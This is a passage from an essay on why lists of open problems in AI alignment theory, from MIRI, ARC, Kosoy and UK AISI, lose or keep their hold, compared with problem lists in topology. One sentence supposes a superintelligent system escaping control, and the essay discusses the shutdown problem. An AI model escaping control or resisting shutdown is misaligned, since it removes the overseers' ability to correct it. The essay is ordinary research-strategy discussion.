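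Some alignment theorists think the danger from AI makes theory more urgent. In his 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, Altair hoped that if the field had as many researchers as nuclear physics or cosmology once had, they might understand agents well enough to reach a good future. A reply that November, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, argued that the theory would have to be right the first time, because nobody could learn by trial and error from a superintelligent system that had escaped control. Other alignment researchers expect to hand most of the remaining research to AI systems before anyone needs a new theory of agency, which would make a long thesis on the subject seem less useful.

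MIRI's shift from research to public communication is the obvious case for pessimism about time as an explanation, but the shift came too late to explain why the original list did not last. MIRI was already regrouping its problems between 2016 and 2018, and Soares reported substantial disagreement within MIRI in 2018 about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Pessimism about time better explains why nobody at MIRI went back to the list.

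ARC's behavior also counts against this explanation. In 2025 ARC published the no-coincidence conjecture, which nobody could disprove without also solving P versus NP. That would be a strange choice for an organization that wanted only quick results. Kosoy's 2026 plan still has several long stages. UK AISI, which has good reason to follow AI progress, is funding new projects instead of deciding it is too late for research.

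Topologists face similar pressure. AI systems have begun to answer K3 problems, as Manolescu and Rozenblyum reported, yet AIM still describes the list as setting the direction of research for a decade or more. The comparison is imperfect because a topologist whose answer comes late loses only priority, whereas a solution to alignment may be useless if it arrives after the systems it was meant for.

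### The case for changing the questions

Short-lived lists may be part of how a theory grows, although all six explanations treat them as failures. Soares gives the example of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic effects but could describe them only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read that work and expressed it in a few equations. Soares did not think the notes would have been worth promoting before Maxwell condensed them. He also believed that researchers often have to clear up one confusion before they can state the next. If so, listing all the problems at once may be premature.

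Topology has an older example. Leonhard Euler claimed that if a solid has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame with flat sides and mitered corners can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Simon L'Huilier went beyond rejecting the claim and found that each hole through a solid lowers the total by 2. *Proofs and Refutations*, by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, describes how people kept changing their definition of a polyhedron in response to such examples. The number of holes turned out to be more interesting than the original claim and is now a basic idea in topology.

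A fixed list would have had drawbacks in alignment theory too. ARC's first version of the no-coincidence conjecture had a trivial answer, so anyone who kept to its wording would have learned little. The compilers of an early list may also have more influence than they deserve, because newcomers tend to work on the problems they are shown. When schools disagree about the basics, a single list can lead readers to mistake one school's vocabulary for the subject itself.

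These are good reasons for questions to change, but people also drop questions because they are tired, short of money or following fashion. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the new version explains where the old one worked and where it failed, as L'Huilier's formula explains why Euler's works for a cube but not for a frame. ARC met this standard fairly well, since it explained what was wrong with its earlier conjectures. MIRI met it with logical induction but did much less well on the fifteen questions as a whole.

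### What the cases can separate

The most informative comparison is between naturalized induction and the shutdown problem. Soares and Fallenstein worked on both at about the same time and later moved on from both, but academics took up only the shutdown problem. Soares and Fallenstein's departure, the age of the field and the expected date of advanced AI therefore can't explain the difference. Outsiders can refute a proposed solution to the shutdown problem, the problem's relevance is obvious, and philosophy journals already publish work of that kind. The comparison doesn't show which of these advantages mattered most.

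ARC's problems are a slightly better test of the effect of precision. ARC moved from heuristic estimators to a precise conjecture, and only a few outsiders responded to either. Precision alone is evidently not enough to attract many outsiders, although the conjecture has been public for less than two years and is extremely hard. MIRI's two agendas similarly suggest that relevance to machine learning was not enough to make a list last.

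The explanations based on definitions and on youth partly describe the same fact, since a field whose members disagree about its basic definitions is roughly what Kuhn meant by an immature one. It may therefore be impossible to separate the two with these cases. The choice of cases is also biased. The shutdown problem and program equilibrium are here because academics took them up, and any similar problems that philosophers read about and ignored would be much harder to find.

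UK AISI may provide a better test within a few years. It has included some of Kosoy's problems, with nearly their original difficulty, in a program where researchers can get money and recognition from universities. If grant holders work on those problems, the lack of credit was probably a large part of the trouble. If they choose other problems from the same pages, the questions themselves are more likely to have been the obstacle.
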